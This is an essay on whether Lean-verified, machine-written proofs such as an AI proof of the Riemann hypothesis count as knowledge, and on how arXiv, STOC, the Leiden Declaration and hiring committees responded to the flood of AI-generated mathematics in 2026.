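When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody had yet fully explained the argument. Philosophers usually hold that people know something only if it is true and they believe it for good enough reasons, called their warrant. The dispute is over whether a computer check is a good enough reason to believe a theorem, since people have long expected to see why a theorem holds.

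### The four-colour theorem and surveyability

The modern argument began in 1976 with Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, a proof that Wilson calls controversial in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (2016). Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand fragments of maps and showed that any smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain one of them. They also showed that no such map can contain one, because a four-colouring of a slightly smaller map would then extend to the whole map. Therefore no map needs a fifth colour. The second step took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody could repeat it on paper.

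In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof must be convincing, formalisable and surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through it and check it. He thought the four-colour argument wasn't surveyable, because its decisive step relied on the output of a computer, which he regarded as the result of an experiment. He concluded that accepting the result as a theorem meant changing what "theorem" and "proof" mean.

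Tymoczko imagined a group of mathematicians on Mars that includes a genius called Simon. After giving many ordinary proofs, Simon starts to announce results whose proofs he says are too long for anyone else to follow. The others come to trust him and write "Simon says" in their papers. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form. People have better grounds for trusting the computer, but they come from experience with machines, not from mathematics.

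Several replies appeared in 1980. Paul Teller argued that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader, since students cannot follow many good proofs. He said that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that surveyability is not part of what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that traditional proofs also contain calculations, and that a person who calculates on paper also relies on experience. Swart (1980) held that mathematical truths are a priori (knowable without evidence from the senses) however people arrive at them. But he proposed a new status between conjecture and theorem for statements that people have verified as well as they can but cannot be quite sure of.

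Teller's point still holds. At ten seconds a line, which is optimistic for dense Lean, reading the original 17.4 million lines of the Riemann proof would take about 24 working years, while reading the compact edition would take a little over five weeks. But shortening the file plainly did not change the theorem from unknown to known.

Lean has also narrowed the gap that worried Tymoczko. The 1976 programs reported that their tests had succeeded, whereas Lean stores the proof, so anyone who doubts a step can look at it. Each part of a long Lean proof is surveyable even when the whole is not. The exceptions are proofs that leave long calculations to the kernel, as Georges Gonthier's 2005 formal proof of the four-colour theorem does in the proof assistant now called Rocq.

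### Belief as a social process

DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis published an attack on the formal verification of software in the same year as Tymoczko's paper. They were less interested in a proof itself than in what happens to it afterwards. An author explains the argument to colleagues, who raise objections. If it survives, it is refereed and published, and most published theorems are then ignored. A few find readers, who restate them, generalise them and use them in other fields, and each use is another test. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that people believe a theorem because it has been through this process. Proofs about programs, they said, are so long and dull that nobody would discuss them with a colleague, so they could never come to be believed in this way.

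In 2026 DeMillo and Lipton went further, writing that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all". In their view, people learn from it only whether the result is verified, and it contains no technique that a graduate student could use elsewhere.

The 1979 paper's account of how mathematicians used to come to believe theorems fits the evidence well. Journal editors also report that people find most errors when they reuse results. But the Riemann hypothesis shows that belief doesn't have to come about the way the paper describes, because number theorists accepted it within about a day, before anybody had read the proof.

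That acceptance still relied on people having scrutinised the tools and the statement. Number theorists had examined Mathlib's definition, thousands of people had relied on Lean's kernel, and others had looked for bugs in it and written alternative kernels. Few published proofs get that much attention, and every new Lean proof benefits from it. DeMillo and Lipton may well be right that trust in mathematics rests on people criticising one another's work, but that doesn't mean people have to criticise each proof separately.

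Their best example is about how reading proofs also helps people improve definitions. Euler's formula says that a solid with flat faces satisfies *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where the letters count its corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 4. Mathematicians argued over such cases for about a century before they had a satisfactory definition of the solids Euler had in mind. DeMillo and Lipton take a lesson from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, that people improve their concepts by picking proofs apart, which they can't do without reading them. This is a good reason to want readable proofs, but not to doubt a theorem whose definitions people have already sorted out.

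### Trusting people and trusting a kernel

If people had to understand a proof to know the theorem, most mathematicians would know very little mathematics. They cite theorems whose proofs they have never read, and probably no single person has checked every page of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups.

In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them had done all the work, and probably none had the expertise to do it. He argued that either people can know a result without having the evidence themselves, by trusting those who have it, or the group knows the result and no single member does. Hardwig found both conclusions uncomfortable, but anyone who rejects both has to deny that the physicists' result is known at all.

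Hardwig's argument applies easily to the classification but less easily to the Riemann proof. When a group theorist relies on a colleague, who relies on another colleague, each chain ends with somebody who worked through the relevant part. With a machine-written proof, the chain can end at a file that no person has read, which is new and makes the comparison with ordinary trust between mathematicians incomplete.

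Kenny Easwaran proposed in 2009 that mathematicians refuse to count some extremely reliable arguments as proofs because they want proofs to be transferable. An expert should be able to become convinced by considering the published steps, without relying on the author's word. One example is a standard test of whether a large number is prime, which involves picking other numbers at random and doing a calculation with each. A number that is not prime passes each round with a probability of at most one quarter, so it passes 20 rounds less than once in a trillion times, which makes the test more reliable than any referee. But a reader of the published result has to trust that the author chose at random, since a dishonest author could search for 20 choices that give the desired answer.

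A Lean proof does not have this weakness. The reader runs a kernel on the whole file, so the author gains nothing by selecting which evidence to show, and the reader doesn't have to take the author's word for anything. Whether this makes the proof transferable in Easwaran's sense depends on whether an expert may use a machine to consider the steps. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, take the stricter view. They value proofs for giving people reasons to believe that don't rest on testimony, since a person can in principle check everything alone. They want proofs to be intelligible and shareable for the same reason.

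Tyler Burge defended reliance on computers in 1998. He held that people are entitled to accept a claim that they understand and that somebody presents as true, unless they have a stronger reason to doubt it. They need not first prove that the source is reliable. Similarly, a reader on page ten of a proof may rely on what they remember of page one without first testing their memory. Burge extended this entitlement to the output of computers built to serve reasoning. A person has to look at the screen to read the output, but what they see there is not part of their reason for believing the theorem, so the knowledge can still be a priori.

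This principle is somewhat harder to apply to chatbots. They also present claims as true, in clear prose, so a reader would be entitled to believe them by default, and only the exception for doubt prevents this. Anyone who has heard how often models "prove" false statements has a reason to withhold belief. The known bugs in Lean's kernel are a much weaker reason, particularly once several current kernels have accepted a proof. People learn these track records by experience, so even if Burge is right about where warrant comes from in the ideal case, a mathematician deciding whether to trust a chatbot or a kernel uses the kind of evidence Tymoczko had in mind.

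Benjamin Friedman (2026), a mathematician, believes theorems that Lean has checked, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He draws on Catarina Dutilh Novaes's view of deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who concedes nothing unless forced to. Friedman accepts that Lean mechanises the sceptic's role, but a person who sees only Lean's certificate has not taken part in the dialogue. By the strict standard he recommends to mathematicians, that person does not yet know the theorem.

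For most people, hearing that Lean has accepted a proof is like taking an authority's word for it. They rely on strangers to have run the checks and read the theorem's statement, and few have a computer that could repeat the checks on the largest proofs. They also don't learn why the theorem is true.

The comparison with Simon fails for the verdict itself. People defer to an authority's judgement because they cannot reproduce it. A kernel applies published rules, and anybody with a large enough computer can apply them again, including rivals with a motive to find mistakes. It applies the same rules to famous authors, though human referees admit that they check trusted authors less. People need to know that a kernel works, as with a measuring instrument, rather than believe that it is honest, as with a witness. They can take a kernel apart and test it, which they could not do with Simon.

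Friedman's standard is too strict as a definition of knowledge, since hardly any mathematician would meet it for the classification or Fermat's Last Theorem. It makes more sense as advice on how to learn. Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, who asks readers to picture a straight line that crosses a circle at three points. People who try find that they can't, and that experience, which no certificate could give them, convinces them that a line meets a circle at most twice.

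### Knowing that it is true and understanding why

The sums of consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, are all squares: 1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. One proof uses algebra. If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², then adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which is (*n* + 1)². Since the claim holds for *n* = 1, it holds for every *n*.

The other proof uses dots. Take a square with *n* dots on each side and add a row along the top, a column down one side, and one more dot in the corner. The new border has 2*n* + 1 dots and completes the next square. Both proofs make the theorem equally certain, but many people feel that they understand why it is true only from the second. The second proof also suggests a new result about cubes. Wrapping a single small cube in layers in the same way takes 7 small cubes, then 19, so 1 + 7 = 8 and 1 + 7 + 19 = 27 are cubes.

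William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work in topology, thought understanding of this kind was the whole purpose of mathematics. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics rather than how they prove theorems, because the second question assumes that progress consists of proving theorems. He measured success by whether people come to think more clearly. He thought people in the four-colour controversy had little doubt that the theorem was true but wanted an explanation.

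In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a machine can check without understanding it. An intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on and use. For most of history, mathematicians produced both together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without having the ideas first. De Toffoli and Duede grant that the Lean proof OpenAI released in September gives certainty about Navier–Stokes, but they call it an answer and reserve the word "solution" for something that is also intelligible.

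De Toffoli and Duede consider an argument equally dangerous if people find it illuminating but nobody has properly proved it. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn made that complaint about some of Thurston's work in 1993. A great insight with an incomplete proof can stall progress in a field, because others cannot safely build on it and get little credit for filling the gaps. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, their reply to Thurston's essay, Jaffe and Quinn objected that he had steered the discussion away from reliability and from honest labelling of what authors had proved.

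Thurston thought that reliability comes mainly from people thinking critically about ideas, and much less from their checking formal arguments. His example was Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed on the strength of its main ideas long before they could check the details. Checking the details then exposed a flaw that took Wiles another year to repair. The experts' grasp of the ideas was therefore good evidence that the theorem was true, but poor evidence that the proof was correct. The Riemann hypothesis has since shown that formal checking can provide reliability before anyone has thought critically about the ideas. Neither case counts against Thurston's view of what mathematics is for.

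Hales most values the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in supporting science and civilisation. (DeMillo and Lipton cite his essay on Lean as evidence that Lean is fragile, but they attribute the essay to Terence Tao, on whose blog it appeared.) Hales and Thurston can both be right, because they describe different benefits. Assurance that a theorem is true lets people use it, and understanding its proof helps them find the next theorem.

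The test for primes shows how useful the first benefit can be on its own. In 1976 Gary Miller found a version without random choices. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, a number *n* is prime whenever it passes the calculation for every choice up to about 2(ln *n*)², a bound that Eric Bach worked out later. For a number with 100 digits that means about 106,000 rounds, which a computer can do quickly. Alpöge's theorem removes the need to assume the hypothesis, so passing these rounds now proves that the number is prime, and people can use this result without understanding his argument.

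DeMillo and Lipton anticipate this reply, saying that nobody goes through the literature removing such conditions, and that an interesting theorem of the form "if the conjecture holds, then …" is valid whether or not the conjecture is true. The theorem is valid, but somebody who wanted to know whether a particular number is prime could not find out from the conditional theorem alone. The practical gain is small here, since other methods could already prove that large numbers are prime, but it contradicts their estimate that an unreadable proof has effectively zero utility.

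Thurston does not speak for all mathematicians. In *As Thurston Says*, Hanna and Larvor criticise writers on mathematical practice for drawing general conclusions from isolated quotations by famous mathematicians, with Thurston's essay as a leading example. They review evidence that mathematicians' opinions about their own practice, including what proof is for, vary widely and are unstable. Some mathematicians probably do care most about whether a theorem is true.

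### Tao's ordering

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist at UCLA, ranked three new results from most to least "digested" and gave a reason for each ranking in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The first two results are about fluid-flow equations whose solutions blow up without any outside force.

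| Result | What people could read | How far digested |
|---|---|---|
| Blow-up for the Euler equations | A proof written for people, and a Lean version | Furthest |
| Blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations | A paper that people could technically read, and a Lean version | The strategy was broadly clear, but the proof still needed a proper write-up |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | An enormous Lean proof and nothing else | Least; a first look suggested that it used the full power of several modern theories |

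The Navier–Stokes proof follows a strategy that experts had expected. It starts with a computer-built approximate solution that repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. A specialist who knows this has a fair idea of why the theorem is true, even if the details are unpleasant to read.

All three results in Tao's order had Lean proofs, including the one at the bottom, so the order doesn't rank them by certainty. Digestion comes in degrees and can continue for years after people have stopped doubting the theorem. Tao described the later stages at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, as reported in Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). Once somebody has found and verified a proof, people have to explain it, then others have to want to use it, and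 finally it may reach a textbook. Engineers and physicists read textbooks, not research journals, so Tao expects the most valuable applications to come only at the end.

Henry Cohn of MIT, in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), calls an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all". His main reason is that people who lack understanding seldom know which question to ask, so a correct answer to the one they did ask may not help them. He compares AI solutions with Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the *abc* conjecture, which has had little impact because other mathematicians have been unable to understand it fully. The parallel is imperfect because doubt about whether Mochizuki's proof is correct also holds people back, since Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a serious gap in it in 2018. A Lean proof removes that doubt, but mathematicians still have to understand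 the argument.

Cohn also says that this work may not get done, because mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making one, even if they end up understanding it better than the discoverer.

A solution that people have not understood might even do harm. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) warned on the social network Mathstodon that a mainly AI-generated solution could contaminate the problem as a source of further advances. He explained that weather forecasters do not need the theorem, because they already know from experience what their simulations can and cannot do. Much of the theorem's value therefore lay in the methods that people would develop while working towards a proof.

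Thurston had seen something similar happen without any AI. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers, like the pages of a book. Within a few years people were leaving the field, and colleagues were warning students that he was solving all its problems, although he thought plenty of good ones remained. He partly blamed his papers, which few people could follow. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into giving others the background they needed, and many of them joined in.

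Researchers did not leave Navier–Stokes in the same way that autumn. The two fluid results on Tao's list came after OpenAI's and are stronger, because OpenAI's solution needs an outside force. But the problem without that force was still open and famous, and the people who solved it included experts who relied heavily on AI. Their success is weak evidence of whether a doctoral student will now choose the subject.

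### What still divides them

Much of the disagreement over whether the Riemann hypothesis "has been proved" disappears once people say which kind of proof they mean. DeMillo and Lipton, De Toffoli and Duede, and the people who ran the kernels could all agree that the hypothesis has a formal proof but not yet a complete digested one. They could also agree that mathematicians now have excellent reason to believe the hypothesis but little idea why it is true.

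They would still disagree about which kind deserves the plain word "proof", and both sides can appeal to history. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago, in which a proof is a list of formal statements and each statement *B* is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, *A* and "if *A*, then *B*". Mathematicians adopted the definition, but Nesterov knows of none who ever submitted a paper written that way. He compares proofs with computer programs. Nobody can explain what a neural network has learned about chess, yet people still call it a program, because they use that word for whatever runs. Mathematicians could likewise decide to use "proof" for whatever a kernel accepts.

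The choice of word matters most in rules. If a prize or a job depends on proving something, it makes a difference whether the first Lean file or the first explanation counts. De Toffoli and Duede quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prizes for the Riemann and Navier–Stokes problems, as saying that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". People who write rules can avoid the argument by stating whether they require a formal proof, an explanation or both.

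The disagreement between Tymoczko and Burge also remains, because philosophers can agree on all the facts about how kernels work and still disagree about whether the resulting knowledge is a priori. The answer makes little difference to mathematical practice, since mathematicians have the same reasons to run a second kernel whether or not they think the knowledge is partly empirical.

A harder disagreement is about how people should spend their time. Tao (2026) argues in *Math 2.0*, the slides for an October talk, that solving problems was only ever a proxy for more valuable long-term goals. The proxy worked while proofs were scarce, because anybody who found one usually learned something worth passing on. Now that AI systems can produce many proofs, he thinks that pursuing solutions for their own sake does harm. Somebody who mainly wants to know which statements are true, as Hales might,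 could reasonably welcome the results if Lean has checked them. Learning more about the proofs would not settle this disagreement, because the two sides want different things from mathematics.

Failing to understand a theorem's statement is more serious than failing to understand its proof. If the Riemann hypothesis were proved, people could know it was true without following the proof, because many of them understand what it asserts about the zeros of the zeta function. But if an AI system proved a theorem built on thousands of definitions that it had invented and nobody had read, a kernel could accept the proof and people would know only that some file had passed. Fetzer's point about meaning applies here, and so does Burge's condition that people must understand a claim before they are entitled to believe it.

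## What do journals, conferences and mathematical societies now ask for?

With AI, mathematicians and computer scientists can write papers much faster than their colleagues can read them. In 2026, conferences, paper archives and professional bodies responded by limiting submissions, requiring disclosure of AI use and introducing ways to test whether authors understand their own results. Some mathematicians want to go further and reject AI-written proofs unless a proof assistant has checked them.

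### More papers than readers

Kallel and El Louadi describe the shortage of expert time with a simple model. Suppose a claim costs *g* to produce and takes an expert *a* hours to audit, and experts in the field have *H* hours a year to spare for reading. A budget of *B* pays for at most *B*/*g* claims, and the experts can audit at most *H*/*a* a year. AI lowers *g*, so the same budget can produce more claims, but it does not increase the number of experts.

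In a hypothetical example, a company spends $1 million a year on one field and produces 500 claims at $2,000 each. The field has 40 specialists who can each spare 50 hours, or 2,000 hours in total. If an audit takes 20 hours, they can audit 100 claims, or one in five. If the cost of a claim falls to $200, the company can produce 5,000 claims, but the specialists can still audit only 100, or one in fifty.

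The starting price is plausible. OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on computation for each problem in its August release, although it did not disclose how many other problems the model had failed to solve. Auditing may also attract fewer volunteers than refereeing did, because people often learn a technique from reading a whole proof and learn much less from only comparing a Lean statement with the intended one.

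The model implies an upper limit on how much people can audit, but that limit can rise. Shared definitions make audits shorter, and universities or companies could pay for more audits. Kallel and El Louadi assume a fixed supply of experts only for the next few years, because more mathematicians are learning to read Lean. Not every claim needs an audit, since nobody will ever use most of them, but readers have to spend some time on a paper before they know whether it deserves more.

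Submissions have risen steeply at arXiv, the server where mathematicians, physicists and many others post papers before peer review. It received 9,869 papers in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, so the monthly total doubled in eight years. It doubled again, to 40,363, in only two more years, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Those papers led to almost 9,000 requests for help from arXiv's staff and moderators in a single month.

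The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference whose papers consist mostly of theorems, has 1,665 submissions on its public list for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. Its programme committee has 99 members, so each would have about 17 papers even if every paper went to only one member.

### Limits, names and videos

Since 1 October arXiv has limited how often anyone can submit. The blogger telescoper (2026) gives the initial limit as two papers a month and points out that it applies only to the person who uploads a paper. Members of a large collaboration can therefore take turns uploading, an option that people who work alone don't have. arXiv's moderators had always restricted people who posted implausibly many papers, but AI has made it unclear how many one person could write. Boboris calls the new limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.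 Authors may still use AI as a research tool.

STOC's committee went further. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, it explains that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. The committee feared that it would have too many papers to discuss properly, that newcomers would not know how high the conference's standards are, and that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own theorems. It adopted these rules for 2027:

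- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- All authors must be human, and their names appear on the paper. STOC had hidden authors' names from reviewers since 2023.
- Submissions are public, which should discourage unfinished drafts and lets reviewers show them to language models without breaching confidentiality.
- An author must explain the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but must disclose it.

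The video is the most unusual requirement. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, an author must appear on screen and give the talk themselves, although AI may help with the slides. Authors may not use the video to correct an error or supply a missing proof, and the committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos. If all 1,665 papers have videos of average length, watching them all would take about 700 hours.

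The talk can reveal that an author does not understand a result, but it is weak evidence that the proof is correct. Kempe could have given an excellent talk on his proof of the four-colour theorem, which turned out to be wrong. Giving a talk also takes time, which matters more to an author who spent an afternoon on a theorem than to one who spent months.

Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, broadly accepts the reasons for the rules but expects some of them to harm people they aren't aimed at. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), he notes that a student may lose out when a supervisor with many projects reaches the limit of five. He also worries that reviewers will mark down non-native English speakers, and hopes reviewers will concentrate on the paper. The video instructions make this worry more serious because they let reviewers reject a paper for a poor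 talk without considering its mathematics.

### Disclosure and responsibility

The most widely supported statement of principles is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 June. A working group of 16 people wrote it over eight months, after a conference in Leiden, and the International Mathematical Union (IMU) endorsed it. Gizmodo quotes one of the 16 as saying that the process "tested everyone's patience", and the IMU's secretary general did not expect every colleague to accept every sentence. More than 130 people had signed by publication, and the declaration's *Signatories* page later listed 4,443.

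The working group asks authors to include a section in each paper on the tools they used, including language models, proof assistants and other mathematical software. Only people can be authors, and they alone are responsible for ensuring that the arguments are correct and for citing earlier work. Since models often omit the sources of their ideas, authors should search for those sources and state openly if they cannot find them.

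The group's advice to mathematical organisations is more demanding. It suggests that their policies could require a human description of any central argument that an automated tool found, formal verification "when appropriate", or an outside review before submission. It also says they should insist on publication in peer-reviewed venues, because a press release or blog post cannot replace scrutiny by other mathematicians. The declaration reflects the state of AI in May 2026. In November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a peer-reviewed paper, so requiring peer review now makes more sense as a way to get results explained than as the only way to establish that they are true.

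The declaration is not binding, and its effect depends on what journals and societies adopt. Many journals and publishers already have guidelines on disclosure, according to the working group, and the American Mathematical Society and the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics have produced related material. Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that journals and conferences urgently need to make detailed disclosure compulsory. The essay opens with an example of such disclosure, in which Kretschmer reports using GPT-5.6 Sol to find historical cases and legal precedents, recall half-remembered words and help with the bibliography, but writing all the text without it. A reader learns far more from this than from a bare statement that the author used AI, and knows which parts to check for invented sources.

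People disagree about how much AI use authors should disclose. In its call for papers, STOC requires disclosure only of substantive use and exempts light copy-editing. In a separate explanation, the committee suggests that every paper include a paragraph on AI use, even if only to say that the authors used none. Fortnow favours this too. Asking for a paragraph in every paper seems the better rule, because an author who wants to hide the use of AI then has to lie outright. When only some papers need a disclosure, readers can't tell whether an author who wrote none had nothing to disclose or was hiding something.

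Some authors will probably hide their use of language models. In a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum (Buzzard, Rute and colleagues, 2025, *Discussion*), Jason Rute recalled meeting a mathematician with a doctorate who had got a key idea for a thesis problem from a language model and did not want to admit it, for fear of being looked down on. Tao replied that if respectable mathematicians use AI secretly, they will find it harder to criticise outsiders who produce masses of poor AI-written papers. He suggested that authors could share their prompts and conversations along with the final text. Others objected that nobody publishes their search history, and that a full record would be too cluttered to help readers.

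Kallel and El Louadi want companies to disclose more than an ordinary author would need to, including how many problems they attempted and abandoned, how they chose the problems, what the failures cost, who reviewed the formal statements, and how many hours the review took. Outsiders could use the number of attempts to work out a success rate, which they could not do for the August release.

### What hiring committees reward

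Young researchers write many papers partly because hiring committees count them. A group of theoretical computer scientists therefore published advice on hiring, which *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) recommends. The group advises committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. It also advises them to test more thoroughly than before whether candidates understand those works, for instance by asking them to explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

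Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that the first part of this advice is already common in Europe. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked candidates for three papers, and the German and Dutch research funders also judge applicants on a few publications. But only one or two of the jobs Huiberts had applied for worked this way. Where the practice applies, a candidate gains almost nothing from having more than three papers.

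This approach could reduce the number of papers people write, whereas a limit on submissions leaves them with the same reasons to write. It works only if committees read the three papers. When Fortnow headed a department, he asked each candidate for a single paper, and he is not sure that anybody always read it. He also warns that once committees judge people by their AI disclosures, candidates will word them carefully, and perhaps misleadingly. A blackboard interview is harder to fake, but departments have time for one only with shortlisted candidates.

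*Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) urges hiring committees to list in this year's job advertisements the activities they expect to remain valuable as AI improves, and then to give those activities weight. Harlev is a doctoral student, and students have the most to lose if departments wait for one another to act first.

### Should an AI-written paper need a formal proof?

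In a 2025 talk, Emily Riehl proposed that mathematicians not count AI-generated text as a proof unless it comes with both a readable explanation and a formal proof. She wanted to protect the literature from "vibe proving", in which people prompt a model until it produces something that looks right. Neither STOC nor the Leiden working group requires this, and the working group asks for formal proofs only "where feasible and appropriate".

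Referees would benefit most. Fortnow expected in *Our Days Are Numbered* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that they could spend less time checking proofs and more time judging whether a result deserves publication. He also thought journals might one day refuse papers without machine-checked proofs. In the invented example, cutting an audit from 20 hours to 5 would let the same specialists audit 400 claims a year instead of 100. The rule would also have kept out the three papers that OpenAI retracted after its October release.

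Timothy Chow, a mathematician who took part in the forum discussion, at first objected that this is a double standard. He asked why it should matter who or what wrote an argument if somebody has checked it properly. Riehl answered that the higher standard is deliberate, because human authors can often use what they know to repair a faulty proof, while a model's text may have no such knowledge behind it.

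That answer is convincing for a proof that nobody has understood, but less convincing for one that a person found with AI, worked through in every detail and can defend. Rute feared that such results would circulate only as folklore if journals refused them. Riehl would accept ordinary prose for a lemma that is easy in retrospect, but would ask for more as arguments get longer.

It is also hard to say which proofs are AI-written. Chow had served on a prize committee that honoured a proof relying on a notebook for Mathematica, a commercial program. He had to email an author for a missing component before he could run it. The proof was partly human and partly automatic, and the rule would have left its status unclear. He also saw that the rule would reward dishonesty, since an author could avoid months of work with a proof assistant by lying about having used a language model.

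A rule based on the argument instead of its origin would avoid this problem. Riehl suggested that authors in general should formalise their most delicate steps, which would move some of the work from readers to writers. Tao described a similar compromise, in which authors formalise one intricate part of a paper and treat results from the literature as axioms. A referee could then get a list of those axioms from Lean and check them in the usual way. This is less secure than a complete formal proof, but it applies the strictest check where people are most likely to make mistakes, and it doesn't require authors to disclose whether they used a language model.

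When the discussion took place, in November 2025, the effort of formalising proofs was a strong objection. Chow mentioned two mathematicians who had struggled for days to formalise a fact so simple that a normal paper would not prove it. The objection is weaker now that experts can formalise a substantial theorem in three days with ordinary AI subscriptions. But even OpenAI, which has very strong models, published its October papers with Lean code for under half of them.

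The work involved also varies between fields. In an area that Mathlib covers well, an author can state a theorem in a few lines using familiar definitions. Elsewhere the author has to write the definitions first, and the referee has to check them. A uniform rule would therefore favour well-covered fields and could slow review in the others. Exempting poorly covered fields would be fairer but would leave them with the least protection. Tao's compromise helps here only if Mathlib can at least express the results the author wants to assume.

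People with little expertise can now produce formal proofs. Eric Vergo, a former mechanical engineer, spent about 100 hours prompting Claude Code to produce more than 3,000 lines of Lean about Chebyshev polynomials, a research paper and a website. All the Lean code compiled, but the accompanying material was full of broken links and bad citations, and Vergo did not know enough of the mathematics to tell whether the code proved the intended theorem. Vergo was deliberately careless, to show how little a reader may learn from the fact that a project passes Lean's checks.

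Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, proposed a way to make such projects much easier to judge. One short file would contain the main statement and use only definitions from Mathlib, and a second would contain only the theorem that proves it. A program could check that the files follow this format, and a reviewer would then have to read only the first. Morrison limited the proposal to results that can be stated with Mathlib's definitions. For other results, people would first have to add the missing definitions to the library.

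Somebody still has to read that file. Kallel and El Louadi propose that journals appoint a named expert to certify the statement, and credit and preferably pay that person. They also suggest labelling each result with one of four levels of assurance:

1. A kernel has checked the proof.
2. The authors have also put the statements in separate files for audit.
3. A named expert has audited the statement.
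4. Somebody has also argued in print that the statement matches the informal question.

OpenAI's August results reached the second level. These labels would help readers, who may now see only that a result was "verified in Lean". The labels don't cover significance, which referees would still have to judge.

### Do the rules work?

Nobody knows yet whether these measures work. STOC's committee describes its rules as experiments and will not announce its accepted papers until February 2027. arXiv's limit is two months old, and the hiring advice has not been in use for a full hiring season.

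Judging by the early figures, limits alone may not reduce submissions. STOC's committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without new rules, and received slightly more than 1,600. Submissions roughly doubled at STOC, compared with rises of 50 per cent at SODA and 66 per cent at ITCS, two similar conferences. STOC's rules may still have helped, since the total might have been higher without them.

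For 2027, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, allows each person to submit at most 20 papers, or only one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. Such limits do little to reduce the total if many more people submit, and by STOC's count ICLR still received 60,000 submissions, three times as many as the year before.

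The number of submissions is a poor measure of success, since a rule could raise quality without reducing the total. STOC could learn more by recording which reviewers watched a video and whether it changed their verdict, then counting the errors that people later find in accepted papers. It would need the same count for papers accepted before 2027 for comparison.

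## How much checking does a model's answer need before it is used?

How much checking a language model's answer needs depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how serious a mistake would be, and whether somebody would notice it before it did harm. A wrong answer might waste ten minutes of a student's time or invalidate years of other people's work.

### Different uses, different checks

| Use of the answer | What a mistake could spoil | Check that is usually enough |
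|---|---|---|
| Explanation read for study | An evening's work | Compare it with a textbook and work through an example |
| Reference or claim about the literature | A step in a proof, or the credit for a result | Open the source and read the theorem itself |
| Computation | Everything calculated from it | Substitute the answer back, or repeat the calculation by another method |
| Lemma in one's own paper | The main theorem | Follow every step and rewrite the proof, or formalise it |
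| Headline theorem | Other people's papers | A formal proof with a vetted statement, or independent readings by specialists |

A textbook is a good check on an explanation of a standard topic, because many readers have already looked for errors in the book. If the student still misunderstands something, the next exercise will often reveal it. Research topics lack these checks, and Riehl found chatbots subtly wrong about them. Somebody learning a research topic needs to read the original papers or ask a specialist.

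Opening a source takes a few minutes and shows whether it exists and what it states. Asking the model to summarise the source is no substitute, since the model may repeat its mistake. A claim that nobody has proved a result is harder to check because no single source can confirm it. An author can search the literature, ask people in the field, and then write only that they know of no earlier proof.

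Many computations are much easier to check than to carry out. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by giving its two factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. The factors were hard to find, but anyone can check them by multiplying. Substituting an answer into an equation checks only that answer, however. It confirms that *x* = 1 solves *x*³ = *x* but does not reveal the other solutions, 0 and −1. If a model's answer is presented as the full set of solutions, or as the smallest solution, the user needs a second method or a proof to check it.

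A paper's author is the best person to check a lemma's statement, because they know what the rest of the argument needs. If they formalise only the lemma, they must still read its Lean statement carefully. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* therefore goes slightly too far in suggesting that Lean lets researchers trust AI-generated proofs of lemmas without worrying about hallucinations. If the author formalises the whole paper, the kernel confirms that each lemma is strong enough for its purpose, so the author can concentrate on checking the main theorem and its definitions.

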